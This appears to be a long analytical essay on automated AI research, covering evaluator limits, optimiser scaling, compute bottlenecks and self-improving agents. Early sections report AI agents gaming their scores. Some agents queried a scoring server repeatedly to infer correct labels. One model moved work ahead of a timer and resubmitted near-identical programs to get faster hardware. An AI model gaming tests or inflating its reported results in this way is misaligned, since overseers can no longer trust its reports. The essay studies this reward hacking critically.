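Stronger agents can improve a score much further, but they are also better at finding flaws in the way it is calculated. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report from April 2026, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in AI safety research. A weak model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

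$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}$$

Two human researchers spent a week tuning four published methods and scored 0.23 on judging which of two chat replies is better. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents also found several ways to get a high score without solving the problem:

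- On maths questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and ignored the weak teacher.
- On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.
- A server scored the agents' predictions as often as they liked, so they could change one answer, see whether the score rose, and work out the correct label.
- In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation.

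Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and the agents found new exploits after each fix. Some exploits also worked on a separate, harder test set because it contained the same accidental patterns. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, says the team detected and disqualified entries that used these exploits. But the score of 0.97 still comes from a test set that the agents could consult as often as they liked.

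The results on other data are therefore more informative. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding, so its gains were not just luck. The second method recovered 0.75 in maths but reduced performance in coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models, on the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted it badly, and they tested only one method.

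A follow-up in August went better. Anthropic had agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. That is encouraging, but the gap between a typical proxy task and a frontier training run is much larger. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

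### A real record and an inflated one

Claude Fable 5 both set a real record and exploited the scoring in a contest based on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The aim is to train a network to recognise 94% of the pictures correctly, as fast as possible, on a single chip. Fable 5 cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.83 by starting with shrunken pictures and switching to full-sized ones later. This technique was common in contests with larger photographs, but no published CIFAR-10 record had used it. Two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could not improve on the record.

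Fable 5 achieved a gain of 22% according to the automatic timer. The researchers removed the changes that only affected the measurement, ran its best program 200 times and found a gain of 7.6%. Fable 5 had moved some of the work to before the timer started. It had also added a 60-second pause to let the chip cool, which saved about nine thousandths of a second. In some attempts, it deliberately used the selection effect by repeatedly submitting near-identical copies of one program to try to get a faster machine.

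In its notes, Fable 5 distinguished these tricks from what it called "genuine" speedups. It often turned to the tricks after it had declared its work finished and received an automatic message to keep improving. Demanding more progress after the good ideas have run out may therefore lead to more exploits. In this case, people could tell the tricks from the genuine speedups because the program was short and they knew what the contest was for.

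### The fixed evaluator as a ceiling

Even an evaluator with no loopholes eventually stops being useful for selection, because once every good candidate gets nearly full marks, the remaining differences are mostly luck. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, says that a self-improving agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it".

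His team proposed a way to raise this ceiling by improving the evaluator along with the agents. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a search in which agents edit their own code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It works in stages:

1. One evaluator, itself an AI agent, stays fixed and helps to score all the candidates.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
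3. At the end of the stage, a rival takes over if it does better on those examples.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, and the next stage begins.

For software tasks, the evaluator was a code reviewer that worked alongside ordinary tests. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator. This is good evidence because the unseen tasks had their own tests.

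The evidence from paper writing is weaker. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the new system's best writer and 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator search, but one of the reviewers came from the new system, and no human reviewed the papers. In mathematics, the new system's best prover had the highest average grade, 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for an older prover designed by people. But the older prover got full marks more often, and the two were about equal without the new system's own grader on the panel.

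In the experiment closest to a search for learning methods, Iacob and colleagues searched for reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. They scored the functions on walking during the search, then tested them on jumping. All five searches produced a robot that jumped when the obstacles in the walking task grew over time, compared with three of five when the task stayed the same. Five searches are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that changing the test can help a method generalise.

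The Red Queen method raises the limit but does not remove it, because each new evaluator must still do well on examples with known answers. Researchers might apply the idea to learning methods by evolving the proxy tasks and keeping those that best predict which methods work best at full size. The known answers would then be the results of full-sized training runs, which are expensive and mostly involve methods similar to today's.

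### Whether a very large gain would be obvious

Such careful statistics may seem unnecessary in the scenario, where the method is far better than any human design, because a 100-fold gain would be obvious. If luck typically changes a method's measured compute saving by two percentage points, the luckiest of a million worthless candidates will seem to save about 10%, while a method with a compute multiplier of 100 saves 99%.

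This argument is right about luck, but mistakes and exploits are a bigger problem, because a leak of the answers can also produce an enormous gain. If one candidate in a thousand has such a flaw and one in a million is a real 100-fold improvement, the search will produce a thousand impressive fakes for every real improvement. Discarding every result that looks too good, as ASI-Arch did, would discard the real improvement too.

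It would be better to investigate these candidates, which is fairly easy when the gain is large. A network that predicts text by looking ahead at later words fails as soon as it has to write, because those words don't exist yet. Testing with new data, a clean copy of the code and a different scoring program would expose most other false gains. A real 100-fold gain that appears in small experiments would therefore probably pass these checks and convince people quickly.

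The argument fails for a method whose advantage appears only at large scale. Suppose that a new method's compute multiplier is

$$f(C) = 0.5\left(\frac{C}{10^{18}}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $C$ is the number of operations in the training run. In a test with $10^{18}$ operations, the new method needs twice as much compute as the old one, so an ordinary search would reject it. At $10^{26}$ operations, it is 50 times better. This growth with scale is slower than Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply for the past decade's improvements taken together, so the example isn't far-fetched, though nobody knows how common such methods are.

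Testing at two sizes could reveal the trend. With 100 times more compute, this method's multiplier would rise from 0.5 to about 1.6. But the search would have to run the larger test on candidates that had failed the smaller one, and most of those would be bad methods. Wen and colleagues had a similar problem. Ideas based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones.

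A large gain could also go unnoticed because no test covers it. For example, a method that let a system keep learning from years of experience might show no advantage in a test that ends after an hour of training. Someone would have to suspect the ability existed and build a test for it, or let the system run long enough for the difference to appear.

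## How much compute it takes to test a new method and scale it up

A developer trying out a new learning method uses compute first to run many small trials and find promising candidates, then to repeat the best ones at larger sizes and confirm that the gain holds, and finally to train a full-sized system. The developer could easily have enough compute for one of these steps but not the others.

### Where the laboratories' compute goes

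Final training runs account for a small share of AI companies' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final runs of its released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is partly a guess. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably make up a larger share of the computation itself, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

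The rest of the money pays for synthetic training data and models that the companies never release, as well as for testing new methods. No public figures separate small trials from large ones, but the total is growing fast. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

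A rough budget shows how the three uses compare. Epoch AI estimates that the final run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips and lasted 90 to 165 days. The middle of that range is about 185 million GPU-hours. Suppose that a search needs a million trials of ten GPU-hours each, followed by 100 confirmations at 1% of the size of that run:

| Stage | Runs | GPU-hours per run | Total cost at $2 an hour |
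|---|---|---|---|
| Small trials | 1,000,000 | 10 | $20 million |
| Confirmations | 100 | 1.85 million | $370 million |
| Final run | 1 | 185 million | $370 million |

The million trials are by far the cheapest stage. They would have used less than half a percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If only one candidate in a billion were good, the trials would cost $20 billion, which was unaffordable in 2024 but is now conceivable.

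The trials use little compute. Ten GPU-hours provides roughly $10^{19}$ operations, enough to train a network with about 300 million weights. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, or 50 million times as many. A search that relies on small trials is useful only if its results still hold at that scale.

### How faster optimisers fared at larger sizes

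Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with optimisers. Many papers have presented rivals to AdamW that supposedly train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten of these rivals with AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They used between one and eight times the standard 20 tokens of text per weight. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's error $L$ as the amount of text $D$ grew:

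$$L(D) = a D^{-b} + c$$

They then used the curve to work out how many tokens of text AdamW would need to match each rival. If a rival reaches a given level of error with 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

Much of the claimed advantage came from poor tuning of AdamW. Several papers had taken their learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing that one setting made training with AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights, a speedup as large as most of the claimed gains. Giving every optimiser the same settings isn't fair either. Lion, for instance, works best when its weight decay (the pull of the weights towards zero) is about six times as strong as AdamW's. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped.

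After this tuning, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, treat the gradient for a layer as a table of numbers and not as a list of unrelated ones. Any such table $G$ can be split into $U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ hold a set of directions and $\Sigma$ holds the size of the gradient along each. Muon keeps the directions and makes all the sizes equal, so its update is approximately

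$$\Delta W = -\eta\, U V^{\top}$$

Muon and its relatives trained models with up to 520 million weights about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, but were only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon's models did no better on ten standard tests, averaging 66.98% to AdamW's 67.15%. A curve fitted to 16 of the runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

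Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimisers can change within a single run. Researchers usually lower the learning rate gradually at the end of training, and the optimisers' error curves may cross several times during that phase. A search that saves compute by stopping its trials early could therefore choose the wrong method. The ranking also depends on the amount of training text. Muon did best with up to four times the standard amount, but two related optimisers did better than Muon when there was more.

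Even the researchers' hardware can affect the result. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked two other optimisers, AdEMAMix and MARS, far ahead of the rest on a model with 720 million weights. Wen and colleagues think its results differ from theirs partly because the two studies used different batch sizes, the amount of text processed per step. Their 128 chips worked efficiently only with large batches, while the other group seems to have had between one and eight GPUs, which suit small batches. They also think the other group tuned its larger models less thoroughly.

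### Whether the gains really shrink

The decline from 1.4 to 1.1 may itself be partly a tuning problem. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, and that it changes differently for each optimiser. They worked out the right adjustments from one principle, which is that a training step should change each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. For Muon, this means a learning rate proportional to

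$$\sqrt{d_{\text{out}} / d_{\text{in}}}$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer. With this rule and a similar one for the pull towards zero, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the wrong rules, its advantage quickly disappeared.

Small mistakes in tuning matter so much because a language model's error falls very slowly as compute grows. If error is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute, then

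$$\frac{dC}{C} = -\frac{1}{0.05}\,\frac{dL}{L}$$

A 2% difference in error is then equivalent to a 40% difference in compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can hide all of Muon's advantage, or make it seem to have one when it doesn't.

Some developers' choices also fit Qiu and colleagues' more optimistic view. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that two leading Chinese models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, were trained with Muon or a variant of it. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error. This shows that Muon works at full scale, but not how much compute it saved, since nobody is known to have trained an otherwise identical version of either model with AdamW.

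A method that saves steps may also not save time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon kept its advantage per step over AdamW on image- and video-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion weights. But each Muon step took longer, so AdamW reached intermediate levels of error sooner. On the much smaller models in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), the standard Muon code took more than half the training time, and AdamW did better on language when the two were compared by training time. Good engineering can reduce that overhead to less than 10%, but a search would have to include that work before it could measure the gain.

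Small trials can also miss a gain that grows with scale, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. *NorMuon* (2025) describes a refinement of Muon that may be a mild example. Ordinary Muon needed 6% more steps to match it on a model with 124 million weights, and 15% more on one with 350 million. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a search that required a 10% gain at the smaller size would have discarded NorMuon.

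Retesting failed candidates to catch such methods can be expensive. In the budget above, retesting one failure in a thousand at 1% of full size would add 1,000 large runs and cost $3.7 billion. Retesting the same 1,000 candidates with 1,000 GPU-hours each would cost only $2 million, but a method that starts to win only at even larger sizes would fail again.

### What METR's expenditure horizon measures

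Qiu and colleagues' rule is also an example of thinking replacing experiments. They used a few lines of algebra to find settings that other researchers would have looked for with many training runs. Whether AI systems can do this on a large scale matters a great deal, because they could soon do far more thinking than human researchers do, while the supply of chips grows much more slowly.

METR has proposed comparing the cost of research by AI agents and by people using an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement on a problem. Agents tend to find easy gains quickly and then stall, so they achieve more than people below that budget and less above it. On the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR estimated a horizon of $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Two older models,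 GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had a horizon of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their programs.

These estimates depend heavily on how much a 1% improvement costs in human labour. If it cost $10,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400, and if it cost only $1,000, the horizon would be $120.

METR interviewed two people who had set 25 speedrun records between them. Each had spent a total of $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs, which comes to about $280 per record. The six records they discussed in detail took an average of 24 hours of work each, worth about $3,600. One of them said that the bottleneck "was ideas, not compute". For most of the agents, however, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. The agents had 32 GPUs available all the time and probably wasted a good deal of compute, but some shift like this is to be expected, because when thinking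 becomes cheap, most of the remaining cost is in the experiments.

The speedrun is also an unusually easy case, because a training run takes less than two minutes. METR notes that testing a new method for training frontier models may take millions of dollars of compute.

### The ceiling when compute stays fixed

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can make up for another. Tom Davidson applied it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

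$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

$Y$ is the pace at which AI software improves, $K$ is the compute available for research, and $L$ is the amount of thinking done by people or AI systems. All three are measured relative to today, so each currently equals 1. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute, and $\rho$ sets how easily thinking can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-\rho)$.

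If $\rho$ is negative, the two inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits the benefit of the other. Suppose that compute stays at 1 while thinking grows without limit. Then $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero, and the pace of progress can never exceed

$$Y_{\max} = \alpha^{1/\rho}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this ceiling is 32 times today's pace at $\rho = -0.2$, and just under 6 times at $\rho = -0.4$. Even a million times more thinking could not break through it:

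| Increase in thinking | Pace at $\rho = -0.4$ | Pace at $\rho = -0.2$ | Pace at $\rho = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that a software intelligence explosion would be tightly limited. They admitted that nobody had a good estimate of $\rho$ for AI research, so they looked at the rest of the economy. In a 2014 study, Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4. The Epoch AI researchers concluded that, with a similar value, the explosion would end before it had made AI ten times as efficient. Davidson could not work out where the tenfold figure came from, but he agrees that $\rho = -0.4$ implies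 a ceiling of about six.

On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. Six times that pace would still reduce the compute needed about 500-fold in a year. Davidson sets a higher threshold for a software intelligence explosion: a gain of at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. That would take about 11 times today's pace, which is impossible at $\rho = -0.4$ but possible at $\rho = -0.2$.

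The ceiling also depends on $\alpha$. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, $\alpha$ should equal the share they spend on compute. With a share of 0.7, the ceiling at $\rho = -0.2$ falls from 32 to 6. For a company that spends much more on chips than on researchers, the result would therefore be closer to Epoch AI's conclusion, even if Davidson is right about $\rho$.

### Davidson's case for a higher ceiling

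Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. In the manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would increase it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

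Estimates over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because firms gradually reorganise their work to suit whichever input is plentiful. This might take a factory decades, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise a research programme in days or weeks.

He also argues that the real bottleneck is the number of experiments, and that each experiment takes less compute as algorithms improve. For example, the speedrun's training run took 45 minutes in 2024 and now takes less than two, so the same chips can run more than 20 tests in the time one used to take.

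A sceptic could answer that tests of a fixed size become less useful as the largest models grow, and that progress depends on experiments close to the frontier. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence that the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't strictly limit progress, but weaker evidence that thinking can replace them, since the research workforce also grew a great deal over that decade.

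Finally, Davidson points out that AI can improve in several ways, and only one has to work. Neither improving the software around an existing model nor training a model on data it generates itself needs many large training runs. The formula assumes that the weakest part of the research process limits the whole, but researchers can switch to whichever route needs the least compute. This supports the general case for an intelligence explosion more than it supports this scenario, in which the gain has to come from a new, tested learning method.

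Given all this, Davidson thinks $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He says that within this range the bottleneck makes little difference at first. The table above supports this for a tenfold increase in thinking, but at a thousandfold increase the results at the two ends of the range differ by a factor of three. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that an explosion as he defines it will happen despite the limits on compute.

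### Two estimates from the laboratories' own choices

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly. They reasoned that a company's choices reveal how easily it can swap one input for the other. If researchers become expensive relative to chips, a company that can easily replace them will buy many more chips per researcher. With $K$ for research compute, $H$ for the number of staff, $w$ for wages and $r$ for the price of compute, the formula implies

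$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu fitted this to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of compute had fallen steeply relative to wages, and compute per employee had risen even more steeply. Their estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, which means that when compute halves in price relative to wages, companies use about six times as much of it per employee. Any value above 1 makes the inputs substitutes, in which case there is no ceiling.

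They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the frontier, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. By this measure, research had become more expensive, because training runs had grown so fast. The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking would bring no progress without extra experiments.

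The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The second estimate is also partly circular, because it uses training compute both to calculate the outcome and to explain it. Denain and Wu's figures raise another doubt. Final runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so much of what OpenAI called training compute must have been used for something else.

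How compute limits a search over learning methods depends on the method. If its advantage shows up in small trials, the limit is total compute, and a clever researcher can save a lot of it. If the advantage appears only near full size, the limit is the number of large experiments, and a researcher can replace them only by predicting their results. Better algorithms don't help much in that case, because they make the experiments and the frontier models more efficient by the same factor.

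### From a discovery to a trained system

Suppose a search finds and confirms a method with a compute multiplier of 100. The developer would already have the hardware to use it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and roughly half of its compute that year went to research and training. Using the new method on those chips would have the same effect as a hundredfold increase in training compute, without building anything.

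Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of compute in frontier training runs at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 5} \approx 2.9 \text{ years}$$

The 90% range for the growth rate, four to six, gives 2.6 to 3.3 years. By the same calculation, a multiplier of 1.4 equals two and a half months of growth and a multiplier of 1.1 equals three weeks, so even the dispute over Muon concerns less than three months of growth.

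The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising only 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than that, partly because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years. If training runs grew only as fast as chip sales, the jump would be worth more, with a multiplier of 100 equal to five years of growth.

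The developer still has to train the new system, and a full-length run takes between three and about nine months. Three months is the low estimate for GPT-4.5, and nine is roughly the point past which Epoch AI calculates that training longer isn't worthwhile. Hardware would have kept improving in the meantime, so the jump shrinks to between 2.1 and 2.6 years. But the first benefits could come much sooner. With a multiplier of 100, the developer could match GPT-4.5 in one or two days on the chips that originally needed three to five months. Training for ten times as long would still take less than three weeks, and the old method would need ten times GPT-4.5's compute to match the result.

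This assumes that the new method runs as efficiently on existing chips as the old one, even though engineers have spent years improving the old one's code. If the new method at first got only a third of the usual speed from the chips, the multiplier would fall from 100 to 33, and the jump would shrink by another eight months.

The method's appetite for data could cost even more. Some methods save compute by making each operation go further but need as much text as before. Normally, the best way to spend 100 times more compute is on a model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much text. For a model like the largest Llama 3.1, that would mean 150 trillion tokens. If the developer can't get more text, it can only make the model larger. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error comes equally from having too few weights and too little text, and that each half shrinks with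 the power 0.3 of its cause. Increasing both tenfold halves the avoidable error, since

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(10^{-0.3} + 10^{-0.3}) \approx 0.50$$

Increasing only the weights, a hundredfold, leaves more of it:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(100^{-0.3} + 1) \approx 0.63$$

Balanced growth would achieve the second result with only 23 times the compute. The multiplier of 100 is therefore equivalent to 23, and the jump falls from 2.9 years to 1.9, not counting any time for retraining. The developer might make up the difference with synthetic text or practice in simulated environments, but generating these also takes compute. A method that learned more from each example, as the brain seems to, would avoid this loss.

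## Whether one discovery speeds up the next

A developer who has trained a system with a new learning method has a better system, but it may be no better at finding further methods. If a search needs $c$ GPU-hours per trial, has a hit rate of $h$ and runs on $G$ GPUs, the average wait for the next discovery is

$$\text{wait} = \frac{c}{h\,G}$$

If each trial takes ten GPU-hours and one in a million succeeds, 100,000 GPUs will find an improvement in 100 hours on average. The new system shortens the wait for the next one only if it proposes good candidates more often or needs less compute to test them. If it proposes them twice as often and the next improvement is as common as the last, the wait falls to 50 hours. But searches tend to find the most common improvements first, and if the next one is ten times rarer, the wait rises to 500 hours even with this better search.

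### A proposer that never improves

Suppose that a proposer draws candidates independently and never gets better, and that the search keeps a candidate only if it beats all the earlier ones. The best of the first $k$ candidates is equally likely to be any of them, so the $k$-th sets a new record with probability $1/k$. The expected number of records in $n$ draws is therefore

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58$$

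That gives about 7.5 records in a thousand draws and 14.4 in a million, so the first thousand draws produce more records than the next 999,000. At any point, the search has to double its total number of draws for an even chance of another record. Even a discovery that allowed ten times as many draws with the same compute would add only about 2.3 records.

How quality varies between candidates affects the size of the records but not their number. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of a million candidates is only about one and a half times as far above average as the best of a thousand. A larger search helps much more if very good methods are less rare than that. For example, if a method with twice the compute multiplier is always twice as rare, searching a thousand times as many candidates will typically find a multiplier a thousand times as large.

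### Forethought's returns parameter

Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion assumes that AI systems already do all AI research, and that the amount of thinking devoted to it grows in proportion to the quality of the software. Its central parameter, $r$, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

Each doubling of software then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. But the software doing the research is now twice as good, so the work goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

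$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

times as long as the last. At $r = 1.2$ the factor is 0.89 and progress accelerates. At $r = 0.7$ it is 1.35 and progress slows down. In terms of a search, $r$ is above 1 if methods that are twice as good are less than twice as rare. At $r = 1.2$ they are about 1.8 times as rare, and at $r = 0.7$ about 2.7 times.

Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled in efficiency every three months. Its median estimate is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling would take about 11 days. If $r$ then stayed constant, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would go as follows:

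| $r$ | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 165 days | 20 months |
| 1.0 | 11 days | 3.8 months |
| 1.2 | 4 days | 2.4 months |

Ten doublings would take 30 months at the pace before automation, so automation saves time even at $r = 0.7$. But by the tenth doubling, progress at $r = 0.7$ is slower than it was before automation, when companies kept adding people and chips.

The full model multiplies the exponent $1/r - 1$ by a number $p$, which is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, or if thinking is only one of the inputs to research. A $p$ below 1 brings every factor closer to 1. The model also has an upper limit on software, and $r$ falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. If $r$ starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. With Forethought's limit of 6 to 16 orders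 of magnitude, progress would stop accelerating after a gain of between 10-fold and about 460-fold, though it would still be fast at that point.

### Estimates of r

Forethought estimates that $r$ is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that there is about a 60% chance progress would keep accelerating after the initial jump. It bases these estimates on how fast software has improved compared with how fast research effort has grown.

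Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collected rates of improvement from several fields. Training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. It doubled about every four months for programs that play Go and every 25 days for those that play the video game Dota, though these figures are rougher. The paper measured effort by the number of researchers and concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which implies an $r$ above 1.

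However, the number of researchers leaves out the chips they used, and including those changes the answer. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI's staff doubled about 1.2 times a year and its compute about 1.9 times. The efficiency of training language models doubled about 1.6 times a year. Compute probably takes about two-thirds of such a company's research spending, and in a standard economic model that share is also its weight. Research input therefore doubled

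$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1.9 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1.2 \approx 1.7$$

times a year, which puts $r$ just below 1. In a software intelligence explosion only the thinking grows, so only its one-third weight counts, and $r$ falls to about 0.3. With $p$ at one-third for the same reason, each doubling would take about 1.6 times as long as the last.

Forethought's median already includes adjustments for compute and for AI systems becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Intelligence matters, because no number of copies of GPT-2 could do AI research, but nobody has measured how many average researchers one brilliant researcher is worth. The figures for OpenAI also exclude ideas from outside the company. The Transformer, for example, uses a shortcut between layers that researchers had developed for image recognition. If research outside the company grew more slowly than research inside it, total effort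 also grew more slowly than effort inside the company, and the true $r$ is higher than estimated.

All these estimates describe years of work on established kinds of software, but the learning method in this scenario could be a new kind. Forethought's earlier paper cites an analysis of algorithms of all kinds, including those outside AI. Over several decades, close to half of the algorithm families barely became more efficient on large problems, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. A new learning method could belong to either group.

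### Agents that rewrite their own code

So far, experiments have tested this feedback directly only on a small scale. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of agents. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, has that agent modify its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 30.7% of the programming tasks in the Polyglot benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the first agent.

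*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a later paper on similar agents, found a mismatch between agents' scores on programming tests and their potential for further improvement, even though the agents edit themselves by programming. The paper's method therefore rates an agent by the scores of its descendants. POISE's best algorithm also descended from one that had scored below the starting point.

The connection is even weaker outside programming, because learning to write better poems doesn't teach an agent to edit code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a fixed, human-written procedure to decide what an agent should change about itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite the whole program, including its own code.

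On programming, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. On predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, their score rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing reviewing agent. The initial 0% is misleading because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. But when Zhang and colleagues stopped the meta agent from changing, the median score was still 0% after 100 rounds, so changes to the improvement procedure mattered.

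They then tested whether a meta agent's skill carries over to a new subject. They took meta agents that had developed on paper reviews and robot training, stopped them from changing further, and had them improve agents for grading olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds, the typical result was a grader with 63% accuracy, while the original meta agent's graders still scored zero. A transferred meta agent did almost as well when it started with an untrained task agent. The meta agents had built a memory for conclusions and plans, and a record of which changes had helped.

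This is the clearest evidence so far that a system can learn a general skill of improving other agents. But part of the gain again came from getting the answer format right, and the advantage of earlier experience didn't last. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Starting from a good human-designed grader, the system raised accuracy from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

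### AIDE² and the ignition test

AIDE², which the company Weco announced in July 2026, is closer to this scenario because its agents do AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe its two nested searches in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. An inner agent works on tasks such as training a model to a high score, within a fixed dollar budget. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps the new version if its solutions do better on hidden data.

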